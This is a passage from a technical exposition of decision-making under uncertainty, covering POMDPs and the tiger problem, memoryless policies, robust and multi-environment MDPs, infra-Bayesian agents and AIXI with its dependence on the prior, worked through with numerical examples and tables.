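where the first sum runs over states, the second runs over observations, and b′ is the belief that follows a and o. The equation may seem to reward an agent for merely believing that it is in a good state. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, this isn't a problem, because the agent computes its belief from a correct model and so its expected rewards are the true ones.

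The contraction argument from the previous section still works when values are given by a function on beliefs instead of a table. So with finitely many states, actions and observations and a discount factor below 1, some deterministic policy on beliefs is optimal from every belief. The argument for Blackwell optimality no longer works, because it assumes finitely many policies, and infinitely many beliefs allow infinitely many policies.

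An agent that remembers its history gains nothing by randomising. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, explain this by imagining that the agent makes all its coin tosses in advance. Each possible list of tosses gives a deterministic policy, so the randomised policy is a mixture of these, and its value is never higher than that of the best one. Finding the best policy is much harder than in an MDP, and is PSPACE-hard even for a finite horizon.

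### The tiger problem

In the standard example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a reward of 10, and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can listen as often as it likes before opening a door, and each time it listens it receives a reward of −1. It hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side otherwise. Suppose for now that the game ends when the agent opens a door, and that γ = 1.

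Opening a door at random has an expected reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. After one sound from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, so opening the right door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward of opening the right door to about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the belief returns to 0.5.

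The belief therefore depends only on the lead, the number of sounds from one side minus the number from the other. A natural policy is to listen until the lead reaches some target and then open the quieter door. If the target is two, the calculation can treat the sounds as successive pairs. Both sounds in a pair come from the same side with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the agent then stops listening. Otherwise the lead returns to zero, so the agent needs 2/0.745 = 2.68 sounds on average. The other rows are calculated similarly.

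| Target lead | Belief when opening | Opening is then worth | Average number of sounds | Value of the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 2.68 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.89 | 5.70 | 4.19 |

The optimal policy listens until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. Listening reduces its total reward by 4.24 on average and leaves the tiger where it is, so an agent that could see the tiger would never listen. In an MDP with known rules, an action can be worth taking only for its reward or its effect on the state. In a POMDP, it can also be worth taking for its effect on the agent's belief. The Bellman equation accounts for all three together, so information-gathering actions need no separate category.

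How much information the agent should gather depends on what else it could do with its time. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues analyse, the tiger moves behind a random door after each opening and the game continues. They find that, with discounting, the agent should open a door at a lead of two. The average reward per step shows why a lower target can be better. With a target of two, a round earns 3.99 on average and takes 3.68 steps, including the opening, which gives 1.08 per step. A target of three earns more per round but takes longer, so it gives only 0.98 per step.

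### What information is worth

With one decision left, the value of each action in the tiger problem is a linear function of x, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right door is worth 110x − 100, opening the left door is worth 10 − 110x, and listening is worth −1. The agent should open the left door if x is below 0.1, open the right door if x is above 0.9, and otherwise listen. The graph of the best value follows the highest of these three lines, so it falls, runs flat and then rises.

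With more decisions left, the agent chooses among policy trees. A policy tree specifies a first action, a second action for each possible observation, and so on until the last step. Each tree has a fixed value α(s) in each hidden state s, so its value at belief b is Σ b(s) α(s), which is linear in b. A finite horizon allows only finitely many trees, so the optimal value function is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. It is therefore piecewise linear and convex, so its graph is made of flat pieces and never bends downwards. Usually only a few trees are best for some belief, such as five of the 27 in the repeated tiger game with two decisions left. With an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex but may have infinitely many pieces.

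Convexity implies that free information never makes an optimal agent worse off. The agent's current belief is the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it might hold after an observation. Because the value function is convex, the average value at those later beliefs is at least as high as the value at the current belief. The difference is the value of the information, and the agent should make the observation if this exceeds the reward it gives up to do so. In the fishing example, seeing the weather at noon is worth 2, because the best plan is worth 8 with this observation and 6 without it.

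An observation that cannot change the agent's decision is worth nothing. Suppose the agent in the one-round tiger game has heard two sounds from the left and may listen only once more. If the third sound comes from the right, its belief that the tiger is on the left falls to 0.85, and the right door is still the better one to open. The agent will open that door whatever it hears, so listening would only reduce its reward. If it can listen as often as it likes, however, it can respond to a contrary sound by listening again. Continuing to listen is then worth 7.84, compared with 6.68 for opening immediately. An agent that values each observation only by its effect on the next decision would stop too early.

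### Acting with little or no memory

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the latest observation alone. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how costly this can be, using two states that look identical and need different actions. Call the states X and Y and the actions A and B:

```
state X:   A pays +1, moves to Y     B pays −1, stays in X
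state Y:   B pays +1, moves to X     A pays −1, stays in Y
```

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the agent is equally likely to start in either state. An agent that always chooses A ends up in Y and receives a reward of −1 at every step from then on. Its value is −8 if it starts in X and −10 if it starts in Y, an average of −9. Always choosing B also has an average value of −9. Choosing by a fair coin toss gives an expected reward of 0 at every step, so its value is 0. Alternating between A and B has a value of 9. A always leaves the agent in Y and B always leaves it in X, so alternating gives an expected reward of 0 on the first step and a reward of 1 on every later step, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

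Randomising helps an agent with no memory here, although it cannot help one that remembers its history. The argument for agents with memory replaced the coin tosses with a list made in advance, such as A, B, B, A. An agent can follow that list only if it knows which step it is on, which an agent with no memory doesn't. If it tosses the coin once and sticks to the result, its value is −9 again. Sinha and Mahajan prove that when the policy may also depend on the time step, a deterministic policy is again as good as any randomised one.

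Randomising does not always make up for a lack of memory. Sinha and Mahajan describe an endless row of cells in which the agent needs one action in cells 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, and another action in the rest. The right action earns a reward of +1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one earns −1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, which does not reliably indicate the action it needs. At γ = 0.9, a policy that chooses actions by time step is worth 10, the best deterministic policy based on colour alone is worth about 4.0, and in simulations randomising did no better. Memoryless policies do much better on some other problems. In *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) cite a large benchmark in which memoryless policies came within 20% of the POMDP optimum on 60% of the problems.

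There may also be no memoryless policy that is best from every starting point. In the example above, the best memoryless policy chooses A with probability of about 0.53 when the agent starts from X, because A is the right first action there, and about 0.47 when it starts from Y. Singh and colleagues give another example, in which two starting points lead to different states that look the same to the agent. In one state, A gives a reward of 100 and B gives −100, and in the other the rewards are reversed, so any change to the policy that helps from one start hurts from the other. This conflict can't arise in an MDP, because the agent chooses its action separately in each state. Singh and colleagues suggest ranking memoryless policies by average reward, which doesn't depend on the starting point if every policy keeps visiting all the states.

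Finding a good memoryless policy is difficult because changes at different steps interact. Suppose the agent in the example acts twice, without discounting, and plans to choose A both times. This plan is worth −1, since the agent will be in Y at the second step. Changing either action alone to B raises the value to +1, but changing both brings it back to −1. Two improvements can cancel each other out because the action at one step affects which hidden state the agent is likely to be in later. Van Zuijlen and Antunes' algorithm therefore changes the policy at one step at a time. It never makes the policy worse, but it may stop at one that no change at a single step can improve, even though a better policy exists.

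A small amount of memory often removes the problem. In the example with X and Y, the agent only needs to remember its last action. *My Brain is Full* (2013) treats an agent whose memory has k settings as a memoryless agent in a larger environment, where the state includes the memory and the actions include changing it. Everything above about memoryless policies therefore also applies to policies with finite memory.

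The choice of what to remember can matter more than the size of the memory. In the one-round tiger game, an agent can follow the optimal policy with a counter that takes five values, from −2 to 2, and opens a door when the next sound would take the lead to three. An agent that keeps the last two sounds and opens a door when they match gets only about 2.3. The counter also needs more values as hearing gets worse. In the repeated game, Kaelbling and colleagues find that lowering the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65 raises the required lead from two to five, and they know of no general bound on the memory an optimal policy needs. However, Van Zuijlen and Antunes cite a result that a deterministic policy can get arbitrarily close to the optimum with a long enough window of recent history.

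### Three standards of comparison

The "best policy" for a POMDP can mean the best policy for an agent that sees the state, one that remembers its history, or one with limited memory. The table gives the value of each in the two examples, where the agent with limited memory uses only its latest observation.

| What the agent can use | One-round tiger game | States X and Y, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
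| The hidden state | 10 | 10 |
| The whole history | 5.16 | 9 |
| The latest observation only | −7.5 | 0 |

An agent in the tiger problem that gets 5.16 instead of 10 has made no mistake. It cannot follow the rule "open the door without the tiger", because its actions can depend only on what it observes. The difference of 4.84 is due to not seeing the state, and better reasoning would not remove it. An agent that remembers every sound and still gets only 3.99 has chosen badly, because a better policy was available. The appropriate standard for an agent that forgets depends on whether it could avoid forgetting, for instance by taking notes.

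Using the first standard as a target can make an agent worse. Engineers sometimes train a robot to copy an expert that can see the whole state. In the tiger problem, such an expert never listens, because it already knows where the tiger is. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) work through a version with perfect hearing. The copying agent sees the expert open each door half the time, so it opens a door at random, which gives an expected return of about −45 when γ is close to 1. Listening once and then opening the correct door gives about 9. Vuorio and colleagues expect the same problem with a fruit-picking robot that learns from people. People feel whether a fruit is ripe, so they never demonstrate turning it to look at all sides, as a robot without touch should do.

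Copying can fail even when there is no information to gather. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, remove the option to listen and set the reward at 2 for correctly choosing the left door, 1 for correctly choosing the right door, and 0 for a wrong choice. An expert that sees the state averages 1.5. An agent that copies the expert without seeing the state chooses each door half the time and averages 0.75. Always choosing the left door averages 1, the best possible without the expert's information. Li and colleagues therefore reserve "optimal" for the best policy given the learner's own observations. Even this standard assumes that the learner could work out its beliefs, which requires knowing the rules p and O.

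## Not knowing which environment is the true one

An agent that doesn't know how its environment works may have several candidate models of it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planners who want to save an endangered bird but whose experts disagree about the right model. A policy then has a different value in each candidate environment, and the best policy depends on how one combines these values.

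### Three standards for the same choice

Suppose there are two candidate environments, E1 and E2, and the agent acts once. A risky act gives a reward of 10 in E1 and 0 in E2, while a safe act gives a reward of 1 in both.

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises the average value across the candidate environments, weighted by their prior probabilities. If E1 has prior probability p, the risky act has an expected value of 10p, so a Bayesian agent takes it when p is above 0.1.

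A maximin policy is one whose value in its worst environment is as high as possible. The risky act might give a reward of 0 and the safe act gives at least 1, so a maximin agent chooses the safe act. Randomising between the two doesn't help, because any chance of taking the risky act lowers the value in E2.

A minimax-regret policy minimises the largest regret across environments, where regret is the policy's shortfall against the best policy for each environment. The safe act's largest regret is 9, in E1, and the risky act's is 1, in E2, so this rule favours the risky act. If the agent may randomise, taking the risky act with probability q gives a regret of 9(1 − q) in E1 and q in E2. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at q = 0.9.

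| Policy | Value in E1 | Value in E2 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky act | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Safe act | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Risky act with probability 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Each rule has an awkward feature. The Bayesian agent needs a value for p, even if nobody has grounds for choosing one. The maximin agent would refuse the risky act even if its reward in E1 were a million. The minimax-regret agent can change its choice because of an option it doesn't take. For example, if the agent can't randomise, adding a third act that yields 0 in E1 and 10 in E2 makes the largest regrets 10 for the risky act, 9 for the safe act and 10 for the new one, so the agent switches from risky to safe.

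### When tossing a coin helps

Suppose that act A gives a reward of 10 in E1 and 0 in E2, and act B gives 0 in E1 and 10 in E2. Either act alone guarantees only 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected reward of 5 in both environments. A Bayesian agent gains nothing from the toss, because it maximises its average reward over the environments. The guarantee of 5 requires that the environment doesn't depend on how the coin lands. An opponent who saw the coin first could always pick the environment in which the chosen act gives no reward.

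Bovy and colleagues treat the maximin problem as a game in which "nature" chooses the prior and the agent chooses a policy. If nature gives E1 probability p, the most the agent can expect is the larger of 10p and 10(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals the coin's guarantee of 5. They prove more generally that, for a finite list of environments, the best guarantee equals what a Bayesian agent could expect under the least favourable prior, provided that a finite set of linear functions describes the value function, as in the previous section.

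The two agents may still behave differently. At p = 1/2, a Bayesian agent is indifferent between A, B and every mixture of them, but only choosing between A and B with a fair coin guarantees 5. Worst-case comparisons also need rewards on a common scale. Bovy and colleagues warn that the policy can be biased if one expert uses units that give larger numbers than the others.

### Exploration as part of the optimal policy

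If the agent in the first example acts repeatedly, it can find out which environment it is in. With γ = 0.9, always taking the safe act is worth 10. An agent that starts with the risky act learns which environment it is in after one step. In E1 it continues with the risky act and gets a total of 100, and in E2 it returns to the safe act and gets 9. Its expected total is 9 + 91p, which is more than 10 if p is above 1/91 (about 0.011). So for any p between 1/91 and 0.1, the Bayes-optimal agent first takes the act with the lower expected immediate reward, because of what it will learn.

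A Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this reasoning part of the model. Its hidden state is a pair consisting of the true environment E and the current ordinary state s. The agent sees s but not E, and E never changes. As in any POMDP, the agent acts on its belief b, which here gives each candidate environment a probability. After a step from s to s′, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each candidate E by p_E(s′ | s, a), where p_E is E's transition rule, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The belief MDP of the previous section then has the pair (s, b) as its state, and its Bellman equation is

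V*(s, b) = max over a of Σ b(E) [ r_E(s, a) + γ Σ p_E(s′ | s, a) V*(s′, b′) ].

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) puts the whole history, rather than the belief, into the state, which also works because the history determines the belief. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns.

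Exploration must also leave the agent able to use what it learns. Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes two environments in which the first action is irreversible. In one, action A leads to a reward of −1 forever and action B to +1 forever, and in the other the rewards are swapped. The Bayes-optimal agent chooses the action that is best in the environment with the higher prior probability, but no learning method is guaranteed to do well in both.

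### Why a fully observed task can become partially observed

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) applies the Bayesian model to agents that train on a limited set of situations and then face new ones. In one task, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must name it. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and the agent keeps guessing until it is right. The picture determines the answer, so this is an ordinary MDP in which the optimal policy names the item on the first guess.

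A trained network will mislabel some new pictures. Ghosh and colleagues found that a standard deep learning method then kept making the same wrong guess. On new pictures, it did worse than both a version that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that tried the labels in order of confidence. All three did equally well on the training pictures.

Suppose that, given its training, an agent should think a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.7 and a coat with probability 0.3, and that it guesses until it is right. Trying "shirt" and then "coat" leads to 0.3 wrong guesses on average, while an agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes if the item is a coat. An agent without memory does best by randomising. If it guesses each label x with probability π(x), and P(x) is the probability that x is correct, the expected number of wrong guesses is Σ P(x)/π(x) − 1. This is smallest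 when π(x) is proportional to the square root of P(x). Here the agent should guess "shirt" about 60% of the time, which gives 0.92 wrong guesses on average.

Ghosh and colleagues call the general model the epistemic POMDP. Each episode starts with an MDP drawn from the posterior, the distribution over environments given the training data. The agent sees the MDP's state but not which MDP it is in. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in new situations equals its value in this POMDP. As in other POMDPs, the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory generally needs randomness, even though no single MDP the agent might face requires either.

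The best policy may also take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a map, which always shows the right enclosure, or look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. Reading the map correctly is better in every zoo, but if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it should look through the windows.

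Ghosh and colleagues tested the argument on video games by training four policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels and penalising each one for diverging from the combined policy. On new levels, the combined policy clearly beat a standard method in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in the maze game, the standard method produced a policy that did worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of sampled environments is a crude approximation of the full posterior.

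Later work extended the approach to agents that learn from a fixed dataset. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) starts with a choice between two slot-machine arms. In the data, one arm pays half the time and the other never appears. An agent with a large enough penalty for unfamiliar actions always chooses the known arm. A Bayesian agent tries the other arm first, which loses a little reward if that arm is worse and gains much more if it is better. On 33 benchmark datasets, the paper's Bayesian method was competitive with the leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies Bayes-adaptive learning to the reasoning of language models. In its small test problem, ordinary reinforcement learning memorised the training solutions and failed on a new prompt, whereas the Bayes-adaptive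 version generalised.

### Sets of environments without a prior

A robust MDP replaces the prior with a set of admissible transition rules, and the agent maximises its value under the worst of them. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) calls such an agent risk-neutral but ambiguity-averse. The agent averages over chance events within each environment but assumes the worst about which environment it is in.

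A multi-environment MDP or POMDP has a finite list of candidate environments, one of which is the true one for the whole run. If the list came with a prior, it would form a single POMDP with the environment as part of the hidden state. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that without a prior, the model isn't a kind of POMDP. The agent has no initial belief to update with Bayes' rule, and must compare whole policies by their worst case.

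Learning can still help a worst-case agent. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the agent presses one of two buttons on every second step. One button gives a reward of 1 on the following step and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew would get a total discounted reward of 4.74. The best stationary policy tosses a coin every time and guarantees 2.37. An agent that tosses a coin only for the first press, then sticks with whichever button gives the reward, guarantees 4.29. The best policy therefore has to depend on the history, although a stationary policy would be optimal in either environment alone.

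Adding more environments can remove this advantage. Suppose the left button works with unknown probability p, between 0 and 1, at each press, and the right button works with probability 1 − p. If p is 1/2, there is nothing to learn and every policy gets 2.37. No policy can therefore guarantee more than 2.37, so tossing a coin every time is optimal again.

The best action in a state may also depend on where else the agent could have started. In a simplified version of another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent acts once, in state C or state D, and an unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects both states. In C, the agent's best action is worth 1 − p. In D, it can take a certain reward of 0 or accept a gamble that yields 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise.

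If the agent is sure to start in D, it should take the 0, because the gamble is worth −1 in the worst case. Now suppose a fair coin decides between C and D. An agent that never gambles gets (1 − p)/2 on average, which is 0 if p = 1. If it gambles half the time in D, its average is

½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every p. A high p is bad in C and good in D, so gambling in D works as insurance. No single policy is best from every starting distribution, as one would be in an ordinary MDP.

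Most methods for robust MDPs exclude such cases by assuming that the set is rectangular, meaning that nature can choose the transitions out of each state separately. Nature could then set p = 1 in C and p = 0 in D. Grand-Clément shows that, for closed and convex rectangular sets, the Bellman equation works again and some stationary policy is best from every starting state. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) notes that randomising no longer raises the guarantee if nature can also choose separately for each action.

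The assumption can make the agent too pessimistic. In the example with C and D, it lowers the best guarantee from 1/4 to 0, because it allows a combination that a shared p rules out. Bovy and colleagues therefore keep the environment fixed. In their tests with a simulated rover that collects rock samples, planning took longer with more environments. But the robust policy's guarantee was close to what the rover could earn if it knew the environment, and far above the worst result of planning for the wrong one.

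### When the true environment is not on the list

A problem is realisable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. When it isn't, a Bayesian agent can become nearly certain of something false. Suppose a skipper thinks the probability of a calm afternoon is either 0.2 or 0.9, and considers the two equally likely, but the true probability is 0.6. After 60 calm afternoons out of 100, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 1,200 to 1 for 0.9 over 0.2. If a trip to sea earns 10 in calm weather and nothing in a storm, and staying inshore earns 7, the skipper values the trip at about 9 and keeps going out. The trip is worth only 6, so the skipper loses an average of 1 a day, while growing more certain of 0.9 as data accumulate.

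Adding 0.6 to the list would fix this, but no agent can list every possible environment. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy argues that an agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, so they have to be simpler than the agent itself. The real world is more complex than that, and may contain other agents that are modelling this one. Even a prior over all computable environments leaves out a world that contains an ideal agent using that prior, because such an agent isn't computable.

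Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to all the bits, so it will be wrong about the ones without a computable pattern. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can contain every distribution in which every second bit is 0, which leaves the other bits open. The agent averages over its hypotheses using a prior, as a Bayesian would, but assumes the worst case within each hypothesis.

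### An update that remembers the other branches

Unlike a Bayesian agent, a worst-case agent can abandon its own plan after learning only something that the plan already allowed for. In the example with C and D, the best plan before the coin toss is to gamble half the time in D. Once the agent finds itself in D and discards everything about C, the worst case for the gamble is −1, so it takes the certain 0 instead.

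Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a finite version of the infra-Bayesian solution. The agent's state of mind is a set of pairs (λμ, b). In each pair, μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ ≥ 0 scales it, and b ≥ 0 is a fixed offset. A pair gives a return function f, which assigns a number to each history, the score

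λ E_μ[f] + b,

and the agent values a policy by the lowest score that any pair in the set gives it. Where the agent has grounds for probabilities, it combines sets by taking weighted averages of their members. Where it has none, it pools the members without weights, so that each of them can be the worst case. This second kind of uncertainty is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

When the agent makes an observation, each pair changes as follows:

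(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λ E_μ[(1 − L) f]).

Here L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others. The first part keeps only the branches that are still possible, and the second moves the expected return of the excluded branches into the offset. The agent then rescales the whole set so that a return of 0 in every history scores 0 and a return of 1 in every history scores 1.

In the example, the agent begins with one pair for each p, with λ = 1 and b = 0. Half of the probability belongs to C, where the agent would have earned 1 − p. On finding itself in D, it therefore has λ = ½ and b = ½(1 − p), and rescaling doubles both numbers. If it gambles with probability q, its score is

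q(2p − 1) + 1 − p.

This is 1 − q at p = 0 and q at p = 1, and the worst case is always one of these two, so the best choice is q = ½, as originally planned. With the offset, an agent that refuses to gamble does worst at p = 1, because it would have earned nothing in C either. If the set contains only one pair, the offset is the same for every action and the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### Testing the idea on bandits

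Aryal and colleagues built an agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem and on bandits, which are choices between arms with uncertain rewards. In one bandit test, the chance that an arm pays 1 can change at every step, but stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. It doesn't respond to a run of good results on the first arm, because an opponent could be setting the probabilities. Each Bayesian agent in this test was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of these combinations favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so the result is due more to those priors than to averaging.

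In the other test, the agent has to learn which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent treats this as Knightian uncertainty. The table shows each agent's total regret compared with an agent that knows the truth.

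| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than the one with the wrong prior. Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts on it, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was 595.2.

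However, the Bayesian agent's prior was extremely wrong. The figures fit runs of 100 steps and a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, which makes the trapped arm worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky world. If the agent gives the risky world probability x, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10x, which is less than the other arm's 0.3 once x is above 0.04. A prior of 10% would have kept the agent away from the trap, though it would still have been far too low. The agent also had the true world among its hypotheses, so the experiment tests a bad prior in a realisable problem, while the case for infra-Bayesianism rests mainly on unrealisable ones. Aryal and colleagues' agent so far handles only problems with no changing state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses, and its regret bounds still grow in proportion to time.

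### Are worst-case rules too cautious?

When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent had about a hundred times the median regret of the Bayesian agent. It spent nearly the whole run on the worse arm to avoid a danger that almost never existed. Ni and colleagues' cautious agent has the same fault, since it never tries the unknown arm, no matter how good it is.

In Kosoy's account of infra-Bayesian learning, the agent assumes the worst only within a hypothesis, and if the truth lies in one of its narrower sets, it can learn this and take advantage of it. How cautious the agent is therefore depends on which possibilities the designer leaves open. In the trap experiment, Aryal and colleagues left entirely open whether the world was safe or risky. If they had allowed only probabilities of up to 3% for a risky world, the higher-reward arm would have been worth at least 0.4, and a worst-case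 agent would have pulled it. But someone has to know that 3% is a safe limit, and people turn to worst-case rules when they lack that kind of knowledge.

Switching to minimax regret wouldn't make the agent much bolder here. For a single pull, choosing the higher-reward arm gives a regret of 9.6 if the world is risky, and avoiding it gives a regret of 0.4 if the world is safe. An agent that minimises its largest regret would therefore choose that arm only 4% of the time. In the example with E1 and E2, the same rule took the risky act 90% of the time because playing safe had the larger possible regret.

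## Optimality over all computable environments

The skipper who considered only probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 lost money because the true probability was not one of them. An ambitious remedy is to consider every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are only countably many, since each program is a finite string of symbols, so a prior can give each a positive probability. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) justify considering only computable environments by hypothesising that the universe itself is computable, apart perhaps from random noise. If so, the true environment is always among those considered, as long as the agent isn't part of that environment.

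### The universal prior and AIXI

An environment ν is computable if some program can take any history h and action a and calculate ν(o, r | h, a) to any desired accuracy. Its Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest such program on a chosen reference machine, which amounts to a choice of programming language. The universal prior gives each environment the weight

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

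Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sees it as combining Occam's preference for simple explanations with Epicurus' advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

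Let e stand for an observation and reward together. The universal mixture ξ combines the predictions of all the environments:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ).

That is, for given actions, the probability of a series of observations and rewards is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the individual environments give it. AIXI is the agent that acts optimally in this mixture:

π(AIXI) = the policy π that maximises V(π, ξ),

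where V(π, ξ) is the value of π in ξ. It is the Bayes-optimal agent of the previous section with the longest possible list of hypotheses. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and researchers usually divide values by the total remaining discount weight (for geometric discounting, they multiply by 1 − γ). A reward of 1 at every step then has a value of exactly 1.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the same sum into a measure of intelligence:

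Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν).

A policy's score is the sum of its values in all computable environments, each multiplied by the environment's weight. This sum equals V(π, ξ), so AIXI has the highest score by definition. No policy scores 0 or 1, because the class includes a "heaven" that always gives a reward of 1 and a "hell" that always gives 0, whatever the agent does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, places universal AI at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood, although much of that understanding consists of negative results.

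### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In a small class, this rules out some policies. In the example with E1 and E2, an act that earned 0 in both would fail because the safe act earns 1 in both. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every other policy is also Pareto optimal over this class.

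Suppose another policy does better than policy π in some environment. The two policies must then choose different actions after some history h. Consider an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards in h, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes π's action and 0 for ever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse than π there. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store h and one action. Any policy that does better than π in one environment therefore does worse in another, so every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always repeats the same action.

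### A prior that makes any policy look best

Balanced Pareto optimality is a stricter standard that requires the highest weighted average of reward over environments, which is the highest Legg-Hutter score. AIXI meets it, but only when the score uses the same reference machine as AIXI's prior. In pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little, because switching machines changes both K and the number of errors in predicting a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that there is no similar guarantee for agents.

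Suppose that AIXI, with some reference machine, begins with action a. Consider an environment in which a leads to hell, where total reward is 0, and every other first action leads to heaven, where total reward is 1. A new prior can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the other 0.001 among all computable environments in their old proportions. This prior is still universal because every computable environment has a positive weight. Under this prior, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

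A prior can also control what the agent does. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always pull the left arm". Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights of 1 to ε. With ε = 0.01, ν keeps a probability of about 0.99. Suppose the left arm always pays 0.2 and the agent has learned this:

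| Next action | Value if ν is true (probability 0.99) | Value if ξ is true (probability 0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow π | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Depart from π | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.01 |

The agent pulls the left arm forever, even if the right arm gives a reward of 1. It could learn that its pessimism about the right arm is unfounded only by pulling it. It would deviate from π only if it expected π to earn almost no reward. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

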